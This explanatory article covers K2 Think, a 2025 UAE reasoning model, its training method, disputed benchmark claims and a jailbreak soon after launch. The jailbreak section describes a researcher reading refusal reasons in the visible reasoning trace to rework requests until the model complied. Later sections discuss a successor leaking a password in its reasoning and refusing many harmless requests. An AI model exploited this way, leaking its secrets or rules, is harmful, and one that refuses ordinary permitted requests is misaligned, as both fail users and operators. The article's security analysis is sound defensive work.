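# K2 Think: the UAE's open reasoning model of 2025, its disputed benchmarks and its jailbreak

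## What is K2 Think, and how was it built?

K2 Think is a language model for mathematics, programming and science questions. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the technology company G42, both in Abu Dhabi, released it on 9 September 2025. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its makers said it performed as well as models many times larger. Outside researchers disputed that comparison, and one researcher used the model's visible reasoning to get past its safeguards.

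K2 Think is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models developed it, G42 contributed computing and advice on evaluation and safety, and the Californian chip company Cerebras supplied the hardware that serves the model to users. The name follows that of K2-65B, a 2024 model, and is unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

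### What the makers released

In its launch announcement, MBZUAI (2025) called K2 Think "fully open source", from the training data to the code for running it. Much of this is true. Anyone can download the weights (the trained parameters) from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The institute also published its code for fine-tuning and running the system, and it trained the model only on public datasets. People without suitable hardware could use the model on a free website. Programmers could ask for access to an API, which lets other software use the model, and Cerebras soon offered free keys to its own API.

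K2 Think is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to the metadata of LLM360's *K2-Think*, a copy of the page where the institute first published the weights. The licence permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. The current model card, IFM's *K2-Think*, adds terms that forbid illegal or harmful use and make users responsible for the results.

However, K2 Think's openness does not fully extend to its base model, a general pretrained model that others can specialise. The institute chose Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, which published the model's weights but not its training text, so nobody outside Alibaba can reproduce K2 Think from scratch. "Open-weight" is the safer description of Qwen2.5, since it means only that anyone can download and run the trained parameters. MBZUAI (2026) conceded this limit when it described a 70-billion-parameter successor, K2 Think V2,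 as the first version "open from end-to-end".

### Training: worked examples, then trial and error

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the makers' technical report, divides the method into six parts. Two change the model's weights, two give it outside help while it answers, and two make it faster. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, which made it a fair test of the method, and partly because a model of that size allows quick experiments.

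Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each next token in finished examples. The examples came from AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, an existing dataset from a team at the Chinese property company Beike. To make it, Tian, Ji and colleagues (*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, 2025) collected 1.89 million queries from public sources, covering mathematics, code, science and ordinary chat. They ran each query through their own reasoning model, AM-Thinking-v1, until a response passed an automatic check. The check compared the final answer with a reference for mathematics and ran up to ten test cases for code. From these examples, K2 Think learned to reason at length and to put its reasoning in a separate block before the answer.

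Fine-tuning quickly produced large gains on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students with 30 questions a year, each with a whole-number answer. The average score for a single attempt rose steeply during roughly the first half-pass through the data, then levelled off at about 79.3% on the 2024 questions and 72.1% on the 2025 questions. Given about 128 attempts at each question, the fine-tuned model found the right answer at least once for 28 of the 30 questions from 2024 (93.3%). It could therefore already solve several problems that it usually got wrong, which left room for improvement in the next stage.

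Most of K2 Think's skill at competition mathematics was available to anyone who fine-tuned a public base model on a public dataset. Tian and colleagues had already fine-tuned the same Qwen base model on the same data, and reported 84.3% and 72.2% on the two AIME sets. Differences in training and sampling may explain why their 2024 figure is higher. The choice of dataset also mattered. When Tian and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same queries instead, the model reached only 70.9% on AIME 2024.

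The next stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems without being given worked solutions, a program checks the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The problems came from Guru, a collection of about 92,000 prompts that an overlapping team had published three months earlier in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025). More than half are mathematics problems and about a fifth are coding problems; the rest are science questions, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and exercises in predicting what a piece of code will do. Each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In most fields a program compares the final answer with a reference, but code must pass all its tests, and a small language model marks the science answers because their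 wording varies too much for a fixed rule.

To turn those ones and zeros into a training signal, the institute used an algorithm with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It comes from the DeepSeekMath paper, and DeepSeek later applied it on a larger scale to its R1 model, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. The model answers the same question several times, and what counts is how each answer compares with the rest of its group. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) gives the calculation in this form:

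Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / (s + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, m is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation (how widely the rewards spread), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, Aᵢ, is the answer's "advantage".

The Guru team used groups of sixteen answers when it trained its own models. If four of the sixteen are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, within a limit on how much one step can change them. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for more than a routine one. The method needs no second model to estimate how well the first should do, because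 it uses the group average instead. However, it gives each answer a single score, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result gets the same reward as good reasoning.

When all sixteen answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason Guru excludes problems that a weak model almost always solved and problems that a stronger model never solved.

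### Two lessons from the reinforcement learning

Cheng and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned model's AIME 2024 score by only about 5%. (The trained model scored 86.3% in their final evaluation, which would be a gain of seven percentage points; the two figures probably come from different test runs.) When they applied the same method and data directly to the Qwen base model, the score improved by nearly 40%. That model learned faster, but it started far lower and never caught up with the fine-tuned one.

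The developers conclude that a strong starting point leaves less room for improvement. They also suspect that heavy fine-tuning makes a model try fewer alternative approaches. Another possible explanation is that many of the training problems were too easy. The Guru team had filtered out easy problems by testing a 7-billion-parameter model, and a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model may well have found many of the remaining ones easy. Its answers to those problems would have received identical scores, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation on K2 Think, but the institute did filter Guru again for the 2026 successor, using its new base model to judge difficulty.

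The other lesson was that limiting the length of answers early in reinforcement learning can harm a model. Several research groups had saved computing time this way, raising the limit later. Cheng and colleagues capped answers at 16,000 tokens, then raised the cap to 32,000, the maximum during fine-tuning. Performance fell under the lower cap, and further training at 32,000 did not restore it. The final model was worse than it had been before reinforcement learning.

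Cheng and colleagues suspect that the cap disrupted reasoning patterns the model had already learned. This is plausible because the finished model writes more than 21,000 tokens on average for an AIME 2024 question. Under a 16,000-token limit, many such answers would be cut off before the result and score zero, even if the reasoning was sound. They did not try a limit above 32,000 tokens. MBZUAI did so for the successor, with a first training stage at 32,000 tokens and a second at 64,000 (*K2 Think V2*, 2026).

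### Outside help while answering

The weights were now final. The next two parts of the recipe use another language model alongside K2 Think, and the released code, *K2-Think-Inference*, shows how they work.

Before K2 Think receives a question, the external model checks whether it is a hard problem in mathematics, science or programming. If so, the model lists a few topics worth looking up, though the code doesn't search for them, and writes a plan based on them. Its instructions forbid it to reveal or hint at the answer. The code then adds the plan to the question as "helpful insights or ideas" and passes both to K2 Think.

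K2 Think generates three answers, and the external model picks the best one, a procedure known as best-of-3. The external model compares the first two answers, then compares the better one with the third. It normally receives only the final answers, without the long reasoning behind them. If an attempt has produced no final answer, it receives the last 2,000 characters of that attempt instead.

The makers settled on this arrangement by trial and error. They tried more than 30 system prompts (the operator's instructions that a model reads before the user's message) and varied how randomly the model chose its words, but both changes made almost no difference. A method that combines the output of several models did slightly better than best-of-3 but needed much more computation.

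### Speed

A model that writes 30,000 tokens before it answers can frustrate users with the wait. K2 Think's other steps add to the delay, because the plan has to be written before the attempts, and the judging can't start until the attempts are finished. The last two parts of the recipe address this delay.

The fifth is speculative decoding. Normally a large model runs once for every token. Here, a smaller, faster method predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one run and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Checking a batch takes little longer than producing a single token, so each accepted token saves time. In its standard form, the method doesn't change the quality of the output.

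The sixth part is the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single processor that takes up most of a silicon wafer, which manufacturers ordinarily cut into many chips. Its advantage is faster access to memory. To produce one token, a model like K2 Think has to use essentially all of its 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common format. An ordinary graphics processor keeps the parameters in memory beside the processor and has to fetch them again for every step, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. At 2,000 tokens per second, without speculative decoding, the hardware would have to move 128 terabytes every second. The Cerebras system stores the parameters on the chip itself, where, according to Cheng and colleagues, the memory bandwidth is 25 petabytes per second, nearly 200 times the 128 terabytes required.

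K2 Think's makers give the example of a long answer of 32,000 tokens. It takes 16 seconds at the 2,000 tokens per second they report for Cerebras, and 160 seconds at the 200 per second they give for a typical cloud service. The 200 figure is a round number for "typical" hardware, not a measurement of a named competitor. The extra speed doesn't improve the answers, but it makes it practical to wait for three of them.

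### What a download contains

A person who downloads K2 Think gets only the bare model produced by the two training stages, which answers once and without help. The makers set out to offer the full system through their website and API, adding an external model that writes the plan and picks the best of three answers. The speed comes from Cerebras's machines.

The published code lets users rebuild the full system, but they have to supply the external model themselves. Cheng and colleagues describe the planner simply as "an instruction-tuned Language Model". The example in *K2-Think-Inference* is Qwen3-235B-A22B, another Alibaba model, which has more than seven times as many parameters as K2 Think. The sample command spreads it over eight processors, so users who follow the example need far more hardware for the external model than for K2 Think.

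The model card does little to distinguish the full system from the bare model. The mathematics scores IFM lists there, beside the weights, are the full system's, including 90.83% on AIME 2024. The bare model scores 86.26% on the same test, by the makers' own measurements.

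## Does K2 Think match much larger models in mathematics?

The evidence suggests that K2 Think does not match much larger models in mathematics, though it is strong for its size. The comparison that put it level with much larger open-weight models heavily favoured it, because it had help that its rivals lacked and at least half of the questions in the largest test were also in its training data. Independent testing placed it well behind the larger models.

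### The claim

At launch, MBZUAI said that K2 Think "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger". That ratio fits DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. K2 Think's technical report also claims that the model beats GPT-OSS 120B, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

Both claims are based on four sets of competition problems. AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 have 30 questions each. The HMMT questions come from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament of February 2025. Omni-MATH-HARD contains the 173 most difficult questions from a larger collection of olympiad problems.

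The makers ran each test 16 times and averaged the results. They combined the tests into a micro-average, the total number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions. K2 Think scored 67.99, GPT-OSS 120B 67.20 and DeepSeek V3.1 64.43. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (Nemotron 32B), which is the same size as K2 Think, scored 65.78. The makers did not claim to beat the best proprietary models, which scored higher in their own results: OpenAI's o3 scored 68.68, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.82 and OpenAI's GPT-5 80.21.

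The table below gives the makers' scores as percentages. The last column and the bare model's micro-average are calculations from those scores.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD | Micro-average | Four tests weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full system | 90.83 | 81.24 | 73.75 | 60.73 | 67.99 | 76.6 |
| K2 Think, bare model | 86.26 | 77.72 | 66.46 | 56.74 | 63.6 | 71.8 |
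| Nemotron 32B | 87.09 | 82.71 | 67.29 | 58.88 | 65.78 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.58 | 84.59 | 81.88 | 57.76 | 67.20 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.87 | 82.49 | 83.54 | 53.22 | 64.43 | 77.8 |

### One test decides the ranking

Omni-MATH-HARD has 173 of the 263 questions, which gives it 66% of the weight in the micro-average. It is also the only one of the four tests on which K2 Think beats both GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. If all four tests count equally, K2 Think falls to third with 76.6, behind GPT-OSS 120B with 78.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 77.8.

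Converted from percentages to questions, K2 Think's overall lead over GPT-OSS 120B is about two out of 263. It answers about 105 questions correctly on Omni-MATH-HARD, five more than GPT-OSS 120B, but about three fewer than that model on the other 90 questions.

The makers explained their choice of average, and it is legitimate. A test with more questions gives a more reliable score, which is a good reason to give it more weight. Weighting the tests equally also has a drawback, because it gives one AIME question almost six times the influence of an Omni-MATH-HARD question. But a lead that depends on the choice of average is weak evidence that one model is better.

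The lead is also small compared with the uncertainty. If the 263 questions are a sample of all the competition problems the makers could have used, a score near 68% has a margin of error of nearly six points either way. Averaging 16 runs doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run uses the same questions. Comparing two models on identical questions reduces it, but a gap of 0.8 points would still mean little. The makers' results show three systems at roughly the same level, which would still be impressive for a 32-billion-parameter model if the comparison was fair.

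### Test questions in the training data

Soon after the launch, the SRI Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich, published a critique arguing that the comparison was unfair. Its most serious objection was contamination, which means that a model's training data includes test questions. A contaminated model may remember an answer or a method for reaching it, so its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. The lab found at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH-HARD questions in K2 Think's public training data, along with about 22% of the questions in LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

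This overlap affects the test on which K2 Think leads. If earlier exposure helped it with three of those 87 questions, its lead over GPT-OSS 120B would disappear. Its lead over DeepSeek V3.1 is larger, at between nine and ten questions.

An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives some idea of how much contamination can raise scores. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete tests. The contaminated copy scored 10.8 points higher on average across those tests, and it scored 40% on AIME 2025, compared with 21.67% for the clean copy. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, had a higher average than both.

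K2 Think probably gained less from any test material in its training data than the contaminated copy did. Test material made up more than a quarter of that copy's training set, while K2 Think's fine-tuning data came from nearly two million queries. But a much smaller gain would still be enough to change the ranking.

The best defense of K2 Think is that its rivals may have seen test questions too. Their makers did not publish all their training data, so outsiders cannot check for overlap in the same way. The SRI Lab could find the overlap in K2 Think's data only because its makers used public datasets and named them. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) lends this defense some support. It found only 3 cases, among 188 combinations of model and test, in which contamination had helped one model more than others. Usually, contamination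 raised all the models' scores without changing their ranking.

That finding describes what usually happens, but K2 Think's case is unusual because critics have documented a large overlap between the test questions and its training data. Its lead is also so small that even a modest advantage from that overlap would account for it. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 may not have had the same exposure to the 87 questions.

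Scoring K2 Think separately on the 86 questions for which the lab reported no match might settle the matter, but the makers' report doesn't give that score. Even that score might be too high. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that models trained on duplicates of some test questions also improved on questions from the same test that they had not been trained on. Training on half of Omni-MATH-HARD could therefore raise K2 Think's score on the other half.

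### Which tests are the cleanest?

K2 Think could also have learned test questions through its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, whose training text is undisclosed. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* describes a study in which researchers gave a smaller Qwen2.5 mathematics model the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, an older test. The model reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a similar model from Meta. This is strong evidence that the smaller Qwen model had memorised MATH-500, but it does not show that the 32-billion-parameter model had memorised any of the four tests in K2 Think's average.

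Alibaba released Qwen2.5, K2 Think's base model, in September 2024. AIME 2024 had already taken place, so the base model could have seen its questions, as well as the old olympiad problems in Omni-MATH-HARD. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 took place after the release, so the base model cannot have memorised them. K2 Think's fine-tuning data appeared later and could in principle include them, but the SRI Lab reported overlaps only with Omni-MATH-HARD and LiveCodeBench.

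*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons to trust the newer tests. The project, from the SRI Lab and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on recent mathematics competitions. Its researchers compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 competitions with those of human contestants to allow for differences in difficulty. Most models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would predict, a sign of contamination. The gap for HMMT was much smaller.

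Balunovic and colleagues searched the internet and found existing problems similar to eight of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, but to only one of the 30 from HMMT 2025. HMMT 2025 is therefore probably the least contaminated of the four tests, although they judged that the questions with matches were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. On HMMT 2025, by the makers' own figures, K2 Think's full system scored about eight points below GPT-OSS 120B and ten below DeepSeek V3.1.

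### Three attempts and a second model

The SRI Lab also objected that K2 Think was tested with an external planning model and best-of-3 sampling, whereas the rival models answered once without help. The score therefore reflects the abilities of both K2 Think and the planning model.

In the makers' published component analysis, the model without a plan or best-of-3 has a micro-average of 63.6, which is lower than those of GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Nemotron 32B. Nemotron 32B beats it on all four tests. Adding the plan alone raises the micro-average to 66.0, and adding best-of-3 alone raises it to 66.9. K2 Think overtakes GPT-OSS 120B only with both, which bring it to 68.0.

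The gains vary from test to test. The full system scores 3.5 points higher than the bare model on AIME 2025 and 7.3 points higher on HMMT 2025. Adding only the plan slightly lowers the AIME 2024 score, and adding it to best-of-3 gains almost nothing on AIME 2025.

The makers' defence is that they presented a system and said so in both the report and the launch announcement. Users of the website were meant to get that system, so its performance is reasonable to measure. The component analysis also let readers separate the model's contribution from that of the system's other parts.

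However, a fair test of systems would give the rivals similar help, because choosing among several answers can improve other models too. Balunovic and colleagues used a similar method when they tested six leading models on proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and picked its own best one. The top score was 38%, and one human grader estimated that scores would probably have fallen below 10% without this selection. AIME questions require a number rather than a proof, so the gain on them would be smaller. But the makers' results do not show how GPT-OSS 120B would have done with three attempts and a judge.

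The extra attempts also weaken the efficiency claim. The makers reported that K2 Think averages 20,040 tokens per AIME 2024 question, compared with 15,971 for GPT-OSS 120B. Their figure for K2 Think covers only the final response. Three attempts of that length would use about 60,000 tokens, not counting the external model's work.

Parameter counts also exaggerate the difference in size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 5 billion in GPT-OSS 120B and 37 billion in DeepSeek V3.1. K2 Think uses all 32 billion of its parameters, so it does far more arithmetic per token than GPT-OSS 120B.

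### Weaker settings for the rivals

GPT-OSS models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which control how long they reason before answering. According to the SRI Lab, K2 Think's makers ran them at medium. Medium is the default, but the makers ran GPT-5 and o3 at high effort and gave K2 Think three attempts at every question.

The lab raised a similar objection about Alibaba's Qwen3 models. K2 Think's makers tested the original versions rather than the improved ones released in July 2025, and they reported lower scores than the published ones. They had time to test the newer versions, since they included DeepSeek V3.1, which came out in August.

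MathArena's results can be used to check these objections, because its researchers ran many of the same models on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. They used each developer's recommended settings, with GPT-OSS at high effort, and averaged four attempts at each question. They ran every model without a planner or a judge, so their result for K2 Think is comparable to its makers' result for the model alone.

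| | AIME 2025, makers | AIME 2025, MathArena | HMMT 2025, makers | HMMT 2025, MathArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, bare model | 77.7 | 83.3 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.6 | 89.2 | 69.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.9 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.1 | 70.0 | 23.5 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75.4 | 80.8 | 61.9 | 62.5 |

The two sets of results for K2 Think itself agree fairly well. MathArena's AIME figure is higher and its HMMT figure slightly lower, and both differences are within the margin of error. The makers do not seem to have exaggerated the bare model's performance on these tests.

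The rivals in the table all scored higher in MathArena's tests than in those run by K2 Think's makers. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but Qwen3-30B-A3B's HMMT score more than doubled. QwQ-32B, an older Alibaba model, scored higher in the makers' tests, so the problem seems to lie in how they ran particular models.

MathArena's average also includes two other 2025 competitions, from Brown and Carnegie Mellon universities. Across all four, K2 Think scored 74.3%, GPT-OSS 20B 80.4%, DeepSeek V3.1 87.0% and GPT-OSS 120B 89.3%. MathArena's method gives K2 Think a margin of error of just under four points. The gap to GPT-OSS 20B is therefore some evidence of a real difference, but not conclusive. The gaps to the two larger models are too wide to be due to chance.

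This was a test of the bare model. The full system's largest gain on any of the four tests in the component analysis was 7.3 points. Adding that much to K2 Think's MathArena average would bring it to about 82%, still five points below DeepSeek V3.1 and seven below GPT-OSS 120B.

The same results show that K2 Think is a capable model. On AIME and HMMT it scored within two points of the threshold for the top 1% of human contestants. It did far better than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, an earlier reasoning model also built on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's model scored 60.0% on AIME 2025 and 33.3% on HMMT 2025.

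### An error in the coding comparison

The makers' report also contains mistakes outside mathematics. It says that K2 Think, with 63.97 on LiveCodeBench, significantly outperformed GPT-OSS 20B, with 42.20, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 36.9. In the report's own table, GPT-OSS 20B scores 73.22, more than nine points above K2 Think. The 42.20 belongs to Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the 36.9 is QwQ-32B's score on part of a different coding test. This looks like a copying error, but it reverses the order of K2 Think and GPT-OSS 20B. K2 Think scored lower even though about 22% of the LiveCodeBench questions were in its training data.

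### What the makers changed later

MBZUAI said that the training data for the successor, K2 Think V2, were "fully decontaminated from downstream evaluations", meaning that its developers had removed the test questions. MBZUAI's listed results for V2 include AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 but not Omni-MATH-HARD or LiveCodeBench, the two tests in which the SRI Lab had found overlaps.

In July 2026, the original model's card, from Cheng and colleagues, still listed the full system's results as "pass@1", which normally means one attempt per question. The label is defensible for the full system, which shows the user a single answer, but misleading on a page that offers the model for download without the rest of the system.

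## Why was K2 Think jailbroken so quickly, and what did its visible reasoning have to do with it?

K2 Think's website let users read the model's full reasoning trace, including its reasons for refusing a request. Within hours of the launch, a security researcher used those reasons to jailbreak the model, getting answers its safeguards were meant to block. The visible reasoning made his task easier, but it was probably not the underlying cause. In the makers' own tests, well-known attacks that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning often succeeded.

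### The jailbreak

The researcher was Alex Polyakov, co-founder of Adversa AI, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses. *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that K2 Think blocked Polyakov's first attempt, but he could see why in its reasoning log. He revised his request over several attempts until the model complied. He called the weakness "partial prompt leaking".

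The leaked text was probably part of the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model. A reasoning model that checks a request against a list of rules tends to write out the rule it is applying. Anyone who opened the reasoning trace could learn which rule had blocked them, so each refusal helped with the next attempt. Adversa calls this an oracle attack, according to SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*. The term comes from cryptography, where an attacker may learn a secret from how a system responds to repeated queries.

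The published evidence is limited. SecurityWeek's example is an answer about hotwiring a car, while Çıtak mentions instructions for creating malware. Neither article reports how many requests Polyakov tried, how often he failed, or whether the answers would have worked. Adversa sells this kind of testing, so it also has a commercial interest in the finding.

There is little reason to doubt that the jailbreak happened, but it is hard to tell how much the visible reasoning contributed. Measuring that would require repeating the requests with the trace hidden and comparing success rates, and neither article describes such a test. The articles also contain no comment from MBZUAI or G42 and no mention of a fix.

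### What the makers already knew

In their launch report, Cheng and colleagues reported results from 23 publicly available safety tests, using 100 cases from each. The "safe score" for each test runs from 0 to 1, so 0.72 means roughly 72 safe responses out of 100. They sorted the tests into four categories and averaged the category scores for an overall score of 0.75.

| Category | Number of tests | Average score | Lowest score |
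|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 7 | 0.83 | 0.49 (physical dangers) |
| Staying safe over a conversation | 3 | 0.89 | 0.73 (DICES350) |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 3 | 0.56 | 0.35 (system-prompt extraction) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 10 | 0.72 | 0.37 (hidden triggers) |

K2 Think scored 0.35 for resisting system-prompt extraction, which means it failed to protect its instructions in about 65 of 100 cases. This score is the most relevant to Polyakov's attack, which depended on learning the model's rules. The model scored 0.47 for refusing to help with cyberattacks, which fits Çıtak's report that Polyakov obtained instructions for malware.

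A score from 100 cases is approximate. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of cases. A score of 0.35 has a standard error of 0.048 and a 95% margin of error about twice that, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.26 and 0.44. Even at 0.44, the model would fail more often than it succeeded. The cyberattack score could be between 0.37 and 0.57, so it is unclear whether K2 Think refused more or less than half of such requests. The jailbreak average draws on 1,000 cases, so its margin of error is smaller, at about 0.03.

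However, that average overstates the protection against a determined attacker, who can choose the method that works best. K2 Think scored 0.96 against one kind of attack but only 0.43 against "Do Anything Now", a well-known family of role-play prompts. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 28% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 81% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests however they are worded. But an attacker who can read the reasons for each refusal should do better than one who is guessing.

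The weak scores are not surprising, because neither of K2 Think's two training stages was designed to teach it what to refuse. The model probably depended on the website's written rules for much of that guidance.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that K2 Think was weak against indirect attacks and wrote of a "need to thoroughly improve our publicly deployed reasoning system". They still described the overall score as a solid baseline, and the website opened with the model's reasoning visible.

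### Can a model show its reasoning and stay secure?

Adversa drew a much broader lesson from the jailbreak, telling SecurityWeek it was proof that "explainability and security may be fundamentally incompatible". In its view, developers have to choose between a transparent model that people can hack and an opaque one that people can't trust.

Visible reasoning has benefits. The American company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with visible reasoning in February 2025. In the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, Anthropic argued that seeing the reasoning helps users judge how thorough an answer is, and that people generally trust answers more when they can see it. An auditor may also spot a faulty assumption that the final answer conceals. K2 Think's makers wanted a public service that outsiders could study and stress-test, as Polyakov did.

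Anthropic also warned that attackers might use Claude's visible thoughts to plan better jailbreaks. It added that models very often base decisions on factors they don't mention in their reasoning. These gaps are a bigger problem for auditors, who need the trace to be a complete and accurate account of the decision, than for attackers, who need only an occasional useful hint and can check it by trying again.

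Some of the best evidence for Adversa's position comes from K2 Think's own developers. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), a December 2025 paper from MBZUAI on a new 70-billion-parameter model, found that the safety of the model's reasoning traces did not always match that of its final answers. In one test, the model had to reveal a password only to a user who already knew it. While checking a user's guess, the model sometimes wrote the real password in its reasoning, even when its final answer was correct. The team saw similar lapses in several proprietary models.

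A model that reasons in writing is likely to write down any secret it compares a guess with and any refusal rule it applies. This is a reason not to show users the raw trace when the model has confidential information, but it isn't a reason to withhold explanations in general. A bank, for example, can explain why its model rejected a loan application without publishing the model's rules about malware.

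Developers can also make visible reasoning safer. One suggestion in Çıtak's article is to filter the safety rules out of what users see. This would keep most of the trace readable, but the filter would have to catch paraphrases as well as exact wording. Showing a summary instead would be safer, but researchers would lose the original text and have to trust whatever wrote the summary. Limiting repeated attempts would slow attackers down, though a free website can't easily stop them from opening new accounts. Çıtak also mentions decoy rules to mislead attackers, but these would mislead honest readers too, which would defeat the purpose of showing the reasoning.

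Hiding the reasoning doesn't make a model secure either. Polyakov said that ChatGPT doesn't show users its full reasoning, yet another SecurityWeek headline reported that security testers had jailbroken GPT-5 "with ease". The UK government has reported that its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

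Security is therefore a matter of how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic designs its stricter ASL-3 safeguards on this basis. They are meant to stop people from using a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company expects such people to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it tries to put significant obstacles in their way. "Fundamentally incompatible" is too strong because other safeguards add to the effort an attack takes, even though visible reasoning reduces it. Polyakov also acknowledged that his attack might not work on other models, because few of them display their safety rules so fully.

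### Teaching the model to refuse

Another remedy is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, so that it doesn't depend on a list of rules in the system prompt. The reasoning trace might still show what made a request look dangerous, but it couldn't leak a list that the prompt didn't contain.

The K2 Team took this approach with K2-V2, whose training included examples of how to resist jailbreaks. In a comparison covering 58 tests, K2-V2 was safer than K2 Think in every category. On a set of 72 tests, it gave the desired response 86.4% of the time, but more than half of the tests on which it scored below 0.8 involved jailbreaks.

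K2-V2 also refused too many harmless requests. It scored only 0.11 on OR-Bench, a test made up of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. A high score for refusing harmful requests is less impressive if the model also refuses many harmless ones, and K2 Think's launch report includes no test for such mistaken refusals.

The K2 Team chose not to train K2-V2 to protect its system prompt. *K2-V2* presents this choice as part of the project's commitment to openness, but concedes that it makes the model less suitable for services that need to keep their instructions private. The paper's safety section doesn't mention Polyakov, but this explanation is the closest the team comes to answering him. The position is reasonable and resembles an old principle in cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. But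 it means that the model's safety can't depend on hidden rules, and K2-V2's jailbreak results suggest that its trained refusals were not yet strong enough to replace them.

### Safeguards that users can remove

A fix to the website would not affect copies of K2 Think that people run themselves. People running their own copies can write their own system prompt or leave it out, and no outside filter or limit on attempts applies unless they install one. They can also retrain the model. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that users can undo trained-in safeguards in minutes, with just dozens of examples. Even if a developer stops offering the download, it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

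Because K2 Think's weights were public, someone with the right hardware and skills did not need Polyakov's method. His finding mattered mainly for people who could use only the website.

The hardest safeguards to remove are those that limit what a model learns in the first place. UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering harmful material out of the training data can be over ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added later. K2 Think's makers could not do this for their base model, because Alibaba had already trained it.

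Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, took this approach in 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights.

Government evaluators found significant gaps in the safeguards of other open-weight models in 2026. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, by running the downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the results as mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws and did not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American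 models tested, though less often than other Chinese ones.

CAISI tested only what users could achieve through prompts. It described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

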